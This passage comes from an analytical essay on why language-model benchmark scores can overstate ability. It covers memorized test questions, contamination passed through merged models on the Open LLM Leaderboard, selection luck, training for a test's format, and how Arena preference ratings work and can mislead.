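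Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. After training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 questions but lower probability to the full text of the questions and answers, while Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. The researchers traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting units there. But they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found almost no exact recall of it.

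*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open. The dispute is mainly about why random rewards work, and the truncated questions remain strong evidence that Qwen2.5 was trained on much of MATH-500. Its score on that test is therefore poor evidence that it matches a closed model. Qwen2.5 was not necessarily weak at mathematics, since Wu and colleagues found it stronger than Llama on their new arithmetic problems too. Wu's and Yan's teams both report similar signs of memorization in the later Qwen3.

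### Leaks in closed models

Closed models can be contaminated too. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that 25% of HumanEval had leaked into the model's training data, as Yang and colleagues note. GPT-4's 67.0% score, which CodeLlama beat, may therefore also have been inflated. In the GSM1k tests, two closed models dropped noticeably with the standard prompt, Cohere's Command by 6.5 points and Mistral Medium by 3.5. An April 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was steady with the standard prompt but lost 3.5 points with the other one.

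Outsiders have fewer ways to find such leaks in closed models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) calls the problem hardest for these models because their developers don't disclose the training data. Many developers also withhold the token probabilities, and filters or hidden instructions can interfere with attempts to get the model to complete a benchmark question. Testers can still compare the model's scores on the benchmark and on a new, matched set of questions, but they have to send the new questions to the developer's computers, where they could end up in future training data. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues kept some finished problems out of GSM1k as a reserve.

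Researchers find more leaks in open models partly because those are the models they can examine. If a tester discounts an open model's score for a known leak but accepts a closed model's score as it stands, the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Running both models on the same new questions avoids this.

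## Merged models and picking the best of many

A merged model has no training data of its own, so a search for leaked test questions has to cover the training data of every model that went into it. From late 2023 into 2024, merges filled the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Leaked questions explain part of their success. Some of the rest was probably luck, because people submitted so many nearly identical models that a few were bound to score unusually well.

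### How merging works

Merging combines the weights of two or more models position by position. The simplest method is a weighted average. If *A* and *B* are the weights of two models and *t* is a number between 0 and 1, then

merged = (1 − *t*)*A* + *tB*

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) treats each set of weights as an arrow and moves along the arc between the two arrows instead of the straight line. If Ω is the angle between them, then

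merged = [sin((1 − *t*)Ω)/sin Ω]*A* + [sin(*t*Ω)/sin Ω]*B*

Suppose each model had only two weights, (0.6, 0.8) in one and (0.8, 0.6) in the other. With *t* = 0.5, the average is (0.7, 0.7). The angle between the models is about 16 degrees, so SLERP multiplies each model's weights by 0.505 and adds them to get (0.707, 0.707). Averaging shortens the vector slightly, from 1 to 0.99, while SLERP keeps its length. The two results get closer as the angle shrinks.

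Other methods start from the changes that fine-tuning made to a shared base model. Task arithmetic adds up the changes from several fine-tuned models, multiplies the total by a scaling factor λ, and adds the result to the base:

merged = base + λ[(*A* − base) + (*B* − base)]

If a weight is 0.500 in the base, 0.502 in a mathematics model and 0.499 in a coding model, the changes are +0.002 and −0.001. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.501, because the coding model's change cancels half of the mathematics model's. TIES reduces this interference by discarding each model's smallest changes, choosing the dominant sign at each position and averaging only the changes with that sign. Here it would leave out the −0.001 and give 0.502.

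*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which resets a random share *p* of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average change the same. With *p* = 0.9, the surviving changes become ten times as large. If two models each keep a random tenth of their changes, those changes overlap at only about one position in a hundred. Yu and colleagues could usually discard 90% of a model's changes with little effect on its performance.

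### Why merging needs a common ancestor

These methods assume that a weight does the same job in each model. That is roughly true of models fine-tuned from the same base, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, typically by less than 0.002 in the models Yu and colleagues examined. Two models trained separately from different random starting points may learn the same skill in different units, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated numbers. Some methods try to match up the units first, but Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues note in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) that these have been much less successful than merging models with a common origin.

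A shared ancestor can still be too distant for merging to work. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens. When Yu and colleagues measured WizardCoder's changes from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama and used DARE to discard just 10% of them, its score on HumanEval fell from 63.4% to zero.

Merging takes very little computation because it involves no training. Mergekit, the most popular merging program, reads a short recipe that lists the models and the method. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that Mergekit then matches the models' blocks of weights by name and combines them. It loads only the blocks it needs at each step, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor.

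### The merging wave

Goddard and colleagues report that people had used mergekit to make thousands of models by early 2024. One user's collection of experimental merges, which includes *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2*, has 1,292 items. Maxime Labonne, who wrote popular tutorials on merging, automated the process. His program picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20, merged them and had the result tested, according to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*.

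The startup Arcee cites the surge of merges on the leaderboard as a reason for joining forces with mergekit (McQuade and Goddard, 2024, *Arcee AI and mergekit unite*).

Many of the merges descended from Mistral 7B. Yu and colleagues made one called supermario_v2, which held first place on the leaderboard in late January 2024 with an average of 75.49. One of its parents, WestSeverus-7B, averaged 75.29. The merge scored higher than this parent on four of the six tests and lower on two.

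In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, a discussion started by gate369, a user who tested models as a hobby said that hundreds of small merges ranked above models several times their size, including Mixtral and Yi-34B, on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The user found the larger models clearly better overall, and also found that a Mistral fine-tune scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges scoring around 76. These were informal impressions, but they suggest that the leaderboard could badly mislead readers who used it to judge how close small open models had come to the frontier.

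### How leaks passed from parent to child

Fine-tuning stores memorized answers in the same weights as useful skills, and a merge can carry both into the new model. A model can keep its skills after losing 90% of the changes fine-tuning made to its weights, so some memorized answers could plausibly survive merging too.

In late 2023 users found TruthfulQA questions in two popular fine-tuning datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback. The discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* traces one leak through four models. A developer trained LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO on Nectar, and someone else merged that model into trinity-v1. Go-bruins-v2.1.1 was based on trinity-v1, and GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B contained go-bruins.

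A user listed ten suspect models from the leaderboard's top 20. Two of them, SOLAR and a model descended from it, were later cleared of this particular suspicion because SOLAR's developer had used a copy of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions. Hugging Face tested models from the list and found them contaminated with at least TruthfulQA.

The case of Marcoroni-7B-v3 was less certain but affected more models. rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, traced its ancestry to una-cybertron-7b-v2, whose successor Hugging Face had flagged for contamination. Marcoroni's developer deleted it before anyone proved that it was contaminated, but by then it had many descendants. One line of descent ran as follows:

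1. Someone merged Marcoroni-7B-v3 with another model to make Marcoro14-7B-slerp.
2. The company Argilla fine-tuned the result.
3. Labonne used Argilla's version in a merge called Beagle14-7B.
4. Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B came from the same line.

Yu and colleagues' table lists both Beagle models as sources for supermario_v1, so the suspect line of models had reached a research paper. Labonne wrote of being "embarrassed" at having unknowingly spread contaminated models, and began rebuilding from cleaner ones. Labonne also thought the merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models, so the leaks may not explain their whole advantage.

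The developer of una-cybertron objected to the "witch hunting", arguing that flagging every model with a suspected GSM8K leak would have ruled out the top 50 small models and that Hugging Face should replace the test instead. Hugging Face replaced it in June 2024.

The developer udkai deliberately contaminated a model called Garrulus by training it on WinoGrande for research, and disclosed this, as *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* records. Others merged it anyway, along with Turdus, which udkai called a less contaminated version. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7-billion-parameter model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. NeuralBeagle14-7B was also suspected of contamination because of Marcoroni.

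Some users believed that small leaks in different parents added up in a merge. That could happen if the parents had memorized different questions, but averaging also weakens each parent's changes, and nobody in these discussions measured which effect was larger. Selection is enough to explain why leaks were concentrated in the highest-scoring models, because a leak raises a model's score and people chose high-scoring models as parents for the next round.

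### Labeling and hiding merges

In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 complained that merges were burying the work of people who trained models. Hugging Face declined to set up a second ranking because some merges were good, and introduced a voluntary "merge" tag instead. It also began hiding flagged models by default, and later added a filter that also hid merges, including "moerges", which combine several models as separate experts inside a larger one. *Merge tags for MoE models* notes that the filter worked only if a model's description was accurate.

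Volunteers therefore went looking for untagged merges. The first list in adamo1139's *Flagging models with incorrect tags* has 13 models, five of which trace back to Marcoroni-7B-v3. Three others descend from a merge of two models that Hugging Face had flagged. Hugging Face also mistakenly flagged ordinary fine-tuned models, including Mistral's official Mixtral Instruct, and at first had no way to remove a flag. Adamo1139 also noticed that some developers had stopped disclosing how they made their models, which made untagged merges harder to find.

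Hugging Face kept the list of flagged models by hand. According to *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, it feared that people would abuse an automatic system to flag competitors. gate369, whose merges had often ranked first, objected that hiding them created a stigma. A maintainer replied that it was almost impossible to reconstruct the ancestry of "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and added that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, test results often did not carry over to actual use.

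The archived data cannot give a reliable count of merges. Hugging Face preserves about 7,260 entries from the leaderboard's first version, but their labels depended on what developers disclosed. The second version had the same problem. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit found merges in the top 50 that their developers had entered as ordinary models. A copy of that version's results on Hugging Face includes a "generation" column that gives a model's distance from its base, from 0 to 10. But it lists the merge T-VisStar-7B-v0.1 as generation 0 and as its own base. The same model seems to appear twice under slightly different names, since both entries have identical scores on all six tests.

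### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose 1,000 models have the same ability and take the same kind of test. If the random errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the largest error averages about 3.2 standard errors. The figure is 2.5 for 100 models and 1.5 for ten, so picking the top scorer from even a short list produces a noticeable bias.

If a model's true success rate is 70%, its score on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or 1.45 percentage points. The highest scorer among 1,000 such models would score about 4.7 points above its true rate on average, even without any leak or dishonesty. Its score would probably fall by about that much on a new test of the same difficulty.

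Merges that share most of their ancestry do not have independent errors. They tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a test that happens to suit one of them suits most of them. If the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, only the part they do not share can separate the winner from the rest. The winner's average luck then shrinks to 3.2 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors:

| Correlation between errors | Winner's luck, in standard errors | Winner's luck, in points |
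|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The leaderboard averaged six tests, which reduces the error further. If all six were like this one and their errors were unrelated, the inflation at a correlation of 0.99 would be about 0.2 points, as large as supermario_v2's lead over WestSeverus-7B.

The calculation assumes that people submit 1,000 models once and pick the best. On the leaderboard, people repeatedly merged the winners and tested the results on the same questions. A model that won partly because it happened to suit those questions could pass that advantage on to models merged from it. Over many rounds, selection can therefore fit a family of models to a test even if nobody trains on the questions, and the errors the models share become part of the score inflation.

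Real models also differ in ability, so a winner is usually both better than average and lucky. If true abilities vary as much as the errors do, and both follow a normal distribution, about half of the winner's lead over the average model is luck.

### What merging can do

Merging can also produce real gains. Goddard and colleagues combined Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, from which they hoped to regain general skills. These are some of the scores, in percent:

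| Model | US medical licensing questions | PubMedQA (medical research) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.9 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.4 | 71.4 | 33.1 |
| Weighted average | 39.1 | 75.6 | 48.4 |
| SLERP | 39.2 | 75.6 | 48.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 36.4 | 72.2 | 41.2 |

The SLERP merge beat both parents on all six tests the team used. Because the team had only a few merges to choose from, luck could explain much less of this result than on the leaderboard, though the lead of less than a point on the licensing questions could still be chance. The merging method also mattered, since the DARE merge scored lower than Meditron on those questions and lower than Llama on MMLU.

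Yu and colleagues found similar trade-offs. They merged a general instruction model with a mathematics model, both with 13 billion parameters. The merged model scored 66.3% on GSM8K, slightly above the mathematics model's 64.2%, and kept almost all of the general model's ability to follow instructions. When they added a coding model and used DARE, the GSM8K score dropped to 56.5%. In experiments with smaller language models, they separated training, validation and test data. Some merges still could not match a model fine-tuned for a single task.

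Companies have used merging as one step in building a model. According to Goddard and colleagues, the South Korean company Upstage began SOLAR-10.7B by stacking copied layers into a larger model, and 01.AI began Yi-9B the same way. In June 2025 the *Large Reasoning Models Leaderboard* from Open R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 in the open, included a TIES merge of three versions of a mathematics model. LLMTailor adapts mergekit's approach to assemble the saved files that let developers resume an interrupted training run. These uses make it unreasonable to dismiss a model just because it is a merge.

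### What to ask for

Anyone judging a merge should ask for its full ancestry back to the original base models, including the data used in every round of fine-tuning. Testing a few common ancestors for leaks can then raise or settle doubts about hundreds of descendants. A missing or deleted ancestor doesn't prove a leak, but it means nobody can examine part of the training data.

The developer should also disclose how many variants it tried, including any it never submitted. Public entries can omit most of them, since a developer can test hundreds of merges privately and upload only the best one. The same applies to a company that trains several versions of a model and announces the best, or tests private variants on an arena.

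The chosen model needs a score on a test that played no part in choosing it or its ancestors. The developer should settle on one model, then run the test once on that model, its best parent and the closed rival. If the developer adjusts the merge after seeing the result and retests it, the new score is open to the same bias as the scores used to choose the model.

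## Training for the form of the test

A model can also score too high without having seen a benchmark's questions, if it was trained on material of the same kind and format. This is called test-task training. Similarly, a student who works through old exam papers learns some of the subject, but also how the questions are worded and what form the answers take.

On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model has to link each answer to a letter and then produce the right letter. A model with little practice at this can know the answer and still get the question wrong. After training on thousands of multiple-choice questions on other subjects, it gets the question right, and the higher score looks like new knowledge.

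### Practice, leaks and ordinary training

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination, in which particular test questions leak, from "biased overtraining" on the tested task. Checks for leaks can't detect overtraining. A matched new test such as GSM1k has the same format as the original, so practice helps equally on both.

Searching the training data for leaked test problems doesn't detect training for the form of the test either. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. A check like this can catch a copied or reworded problem, but a new task in the style of Terminal-Bench should pass because it isn't a leak.

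Researchers disagree about whether such practice is legitimate. *Task Contamination* (2023) counted any training on examples of a task as contamination. It was examining claims that models could do a task after seeing few or no examples, which earlier practice does undermine. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Developers can train for a test without writing any practice questions. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3, for instance, chose their mix of pre-training data partly by checking which mixes gave better benchmark results.

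Ordinary training also raises benchmark scores, and there is no sharp line between it and training for the form of the test. The most useful question is whether the improvement remains when the test's format changes.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them into models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pre-training. To compare the two groups fairly, they estimated the computation that went into each model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, for example, took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

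accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *C* is the computation, *c* is the level below which models only guess, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' lead at equal computation, which was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the practice had not simply pushed every model to the same ceiling.

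The researchers also changed the format of the tests. In a "cloze" version, the model doesn't see a list of options, and the harness compares the probabilities of whole answers. These are the differences between newer and older models at equal computation, in percentage points:

| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
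| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the differences in the cloze column is statistically significant. If the newer models had mainly memorized MMLU, listing the answer options should not have given them a similar lead on ARC and HellaSwag. Most of their advantage seems to have come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format, so the older models may have caught up partly by learning the subject. Equal scores at equal training computation also don't rule out progress. Llama 3 8B took about as much computation to train as Llama 2 70B and nearly matched it, but is much cheaper to run.

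Unequal practice can also make a model look worse than it is. The Pythia models, whose training data probably contained few test-like questions, did no better than guessing on either benchmark. After practice on such questions, they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Outsiders can give open-weight models this practice, but they usually can't retrain closed ones, so comparing their raw scores may be unfair to either.

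### The cheap reasoning models of 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In early 2025 three academic teams announced small or cheap open models that equaled or beat it:

- **Sky-T1.** NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, a post by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed a model "on par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding benchmarks" for under $450. The team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples from QwQ, another Alibaba model.
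- **s1.** Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. They also made the model think longer by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop.
- **DeepScaleR.** Luo, Tan and colleagues spent $4,500 training R1-Distill 1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems.

The teams published these scores, in percent:

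| Model | Test | Starting model | New model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| Sky-T1 | MATH-500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| Sky-T1 | GPQA-Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 75.2 |
| s1 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 44.6 |
| s1 | MATH-500 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 85.5 |
| s1 | GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 59.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 43.1 | 40.0 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH-500 | 82.8 | 87.8 | 81.4 |

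Two of the claims depend on which figures for o1-preview we use. Sky-T1 scores lower than o1-preview on both mathematics tests if we use the higher figures in the s1 paper, and DeepScaleR scores lower on AIME. Even with the lower figures, Sky-T1's lead on AIME is one question out of 30, well within the variation between runs. On MATH-500, DeepScaleR's starting model had already passed o1-preview before the new training, and s1's was only 1.5 points behind.

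All three teams trained on older competition problems. DeepScaleR's training set, for instance, included AIME papers from 1984 to 2023. Luo and colleagues checked for overlap with the test questions, as did Muennighoff and colleagues, so this was practice for the exam and not necessarily a leak of its questions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a model never has to write a proof for someone else to check.

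On GPQA-Diamond, Sky-T1 was 18 points behind o1-preview and s1 was 14 behind. But both scored more than ten points above their starting model, so the training did more than prepare them for AIME. Sky-T1's own figures also support its claim about coding. It trailed o1-preview by 6.6 points on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but led by about two points on the medium and hard ones. "On par in competition mathematics and some coding" would have been a reasonable claim.

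Luo and colleagues reported results only for mathematics. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives an indirect hint of how DeepScaleR's training data affects performance in other subjects. Training on that data raised one small Qwen3 model's GPQA score from 29.7% to 33.1% but lowered a larger one's from 43.6% to 41.8%.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested s1.1, an improved version of s1, on a wider range of tasks. The model scored 44.0% on the newer AIME 2025, compared with 16.7% for the starting model, and also did better on science and coding. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 79.1% to 52.8%.

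That drop may reflect how the test was scored rather than a loss of ability. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without writing out its reasoning, and the same weights scored 42.9% on IFEval with reasoning and 90.5% without. The harness may have scored the reasoning as part of the answer, which would make any model that writes out its reasoning look bad at following instructions.

In a separate experiment, Huan and colleagues trained one base model in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The version trained to imitate worked solutions scored 52.0% on AIME 2024, and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 55.7%. On LiveCodeBench, where the base model scored 29.7%, the imitation version fell to 21.9% and the reinforcement learning version rose to 40.6%. The AIME scores alone would have made the two versions look about equally good.

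Broader training can also improve small models in more areas. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training the model DeepScaleR started from on DeepScaleR's mathematics problems and about 96,000 tasks in coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Scores rose in all five areas, but some of the training tasks resembled the tests. The largest gain, 54.8%, was on puzzles from the same collection of generators as the training puzzles, and the instruction data resembled the IFEval test.

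### When narrow parity is enough

A company that wants a model to review contracts has no reason to care about its AIME score. If an open model reviews contracts as well as a frontier model, the company can use it, and the company should want the model to be trained on that job. But a claim that the open model matches the frontier model is still easy to overstate.

In November 2026 the startup Noeri announced that it could specialize open-weight models until they outperformed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol at a fraction of the cost. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) gives results for eight benchmarks. The table compares Noeri's best score on each with the better of the two closed models, in percent:

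| Benchmark | Noeri | Best closed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5 | 18.5 | +22.0 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4 | 35.8 | +14.6 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8 | 56.0 | +11.8 |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0 | 55.4 | +10.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 66.1 | 61.0 | +5.1 |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 0 |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | 75.7 | 75.8 | −0.1 |
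| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0 | 81.4 | −1.4 |

The first four leads are large compared with the standard errors Noeri reports. The lead on HealthBench could be due to chance, and on the last three tests Noeri's systems were level or slightly behind. The evidence for the claim about cost is also mixed. On Harvey LAB, Noeri's best system cost $0.92 per task, compared with $6.40 for Opus 5.5. But on AutomationBench its best system cost more than Opus 5.5, and the cheaper version led by only 1.5 points, well within the margin of error.

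Each of these systems is specialized for a different job, so the results don't show that any one open model matches the frontier. Noeri also left out Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest closed model, and compared its systems with the two models it says most teams use.

Noeri says the gains hold on tasks its systems had never seen. That would rule out memorized answers, but if the unseen tasks came from the same benchmarks, they would still have the same format and marking rules as the tasks the systems had seen. A law firm considering the system should have its own lawyers write and mark new tasks based on the firm's work, and run them on a version Noeri has fixed beforehand.

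Noeri improves the harness as well as the model, so some of its advantage might disappear if Opus 5.5 had the same tools, instructions and worked examples. The source of the advantage may not matter to a buyer choosing between finished products, but it matters to anyone citing the result as evidence about open weights. The comparison should also include the cost of specializing the model, which a price per task may leave out.

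### Changing the format

A reader can often check for test-task training by comparing the gain on the advertised benchmark with the gain on another test of the same skill in a different format:

share carried over = gain on the second test / gain on the advertised test

In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the newer models led the older ones on MMLU by about 7 points when the questions were multiple choice. With the same questions in cloze form, the lead was less than 1 point, only about a tenth as large.

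DeepScaleR is a less clear case. It gained 14.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 3.7, about a quarter as much, on MinervaMath, a set of university science and mathematics problems. Its starting model had similar scores on both, 28.8% and 26.5%, so there was about as much room to improve on each. The independent re-tests described earlier found an AIME gain of only 8 to 10 points, which would make the MinervaMath gain around 40% as large. MinervaMath also covers somewhat different material, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

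Calculating the share from percentage points is safer than using relative gains. Huan and colleagues divide each gain by the starting score, which gives one of their models a transfer index of 741.5% on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, even though it got worse on two of the four tests. The index is so high because the score on a planning test rose from 10.7% for the base model to 69.3% after training.

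When there is no starting model to compare with, a tester can check whether the gap between the open and closed models changes with the format. If they tie on multiple-choice questions, the tester can remove the options and have both write their answers. A similar drop for both suggests that the new format is harder. If the open model drops much further, the tie depended on the format, and if the closed model does, the original test understated the open model's relative ability. The tester should read a sample of the wrong answers before drawing either conclusion, because a harness that fails to parse one model's answers would produce the same pattern.

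## Human-preference arenas as evidence

In an arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors write the prompts, so there are no fixed questions to leak and no fixed format to practice for. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, started in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

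### From votes to ratings

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins, but a model that mostly faced weak opponents would then rank too high. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for estimating strength from paired contests. It gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The resulting ratings can be used to compare two models even if voters never saw them side by side. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A is four times as strong as C and should win 80% of their contests.

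Arena publishes the strengths as ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where *R* = 400 log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the formula is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 to every rating would leave the predicted win rates unchanged. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best closed model's lead over the best open one in March 2026 at 49 points, or 3.4%. A 49-point lead corresponds to a 57% win rate for the closed model. The percentage is meaningless because it depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

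In the November standings, first and 15th place were 34 points apart, so voters should prefer the leader to the 15th model only about 55% of the time on the prompts they bring. The two models may be equally good, each may be better at different things, or most of the prompts may be too easy to separate them.

Chance adds further uncertainty. When a model faces opponents of similar strength, a rating based on *n* votes has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points. For 4,273 votes, the 95% margin is about 10 points either way, which matches the leader's margin in a slightly earlier Arena table. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked 31st in that table, but with a margin of 9 points, its true rank could have been anywhere from 13th to 54th.

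### The case for arenas

Users write new prompts for the arena, so developers can't have their models memorize them in advance. The prompts also reflect what people want from a model, including many requests that have no answer key, such as making an email friendlier. People judge the answers themselves, which avoids scoring errors by an automated harness. When the arena had collected about 240,000 votes, its founders compared crowd votes with expert judgments and found good agreement. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, dislikes most leaderboards but counts this one among the best.

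Some of the prompts are repeated, however. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that the arena had sent to models from the company Cohere, and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena has since strengthened its limits on repeated prompts, and these limits now remove about 10% of votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

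### What voters miss

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to spot a confident mistake. In the 2023 imitation experiment, crowd workers approved of models that had copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges penalized factual errors less than they penalized short or ungrammatical answers.

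Easy prompts hide differences too. In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5% of the total but separate the models more sharply. Suppose a closed model beats an open one on 80% of these prompts and wins half the time on all the others. Its overall win rate is

0.055 × 0.80 + 0.945 × 0.50 ≈ 0.517

or a lead of about 11 rating points. On the expert prompts alone, it would lead by about 240. A user with difficult questions should therefore look at the expert ranking before concluding that two models are level.

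Some kinds of work barely appear in the arena. At the time of Singh and colleagues' study, it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents. Its users were disproportionately software developers and liked puzzles such as counting the *r*'s in "strawberry".

### Style control

In 2024 users wondered why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Part of the answer was that voters like long, heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separated this effect by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The formula becomes

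log-odds that *i* beats *j* = 0.00576(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature sways votes. The factor 0.00576, which is (ln 10)/400, converts ratings into log-odds. The software estimates the ratings and the γs together from the votes.

Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one 57% of the time, a lead of 50 points. If extra length alone adds 30 points, as estimated by the γs, the style-controlled lead is 20 points, and the wordy model would be expected to win only 53% of the time if both wrote in the same style.

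Length had a much larger effect than formatting. When the rankings controlled for style, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, so style effects had made at least one open model look worse than it was.

Style control may also remove credit a model deserves, such as when a longer answer wins because it covers a point the shorter one missed. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, and warned that cheerful answers might also tend to be better. In August 2025 it went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. Since May 2026 it has used extra terms of the same kind to correct for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters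 favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues argued that the arena's policies favored a few large companies. They combined records of about two million votes and audited 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models and suspected that the arena was showing them too rarely.

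Developers could test unreleased models under code names and publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models who had made them, and attributed 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 to Meta and 10 to Google. The method is approximate because models can be wrong about their origins.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B in LMArena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the two margins of error overlapped, and chance easily explains the 17-point gap. But a developer who is allowed to publish only the better score still benefits from that chance.

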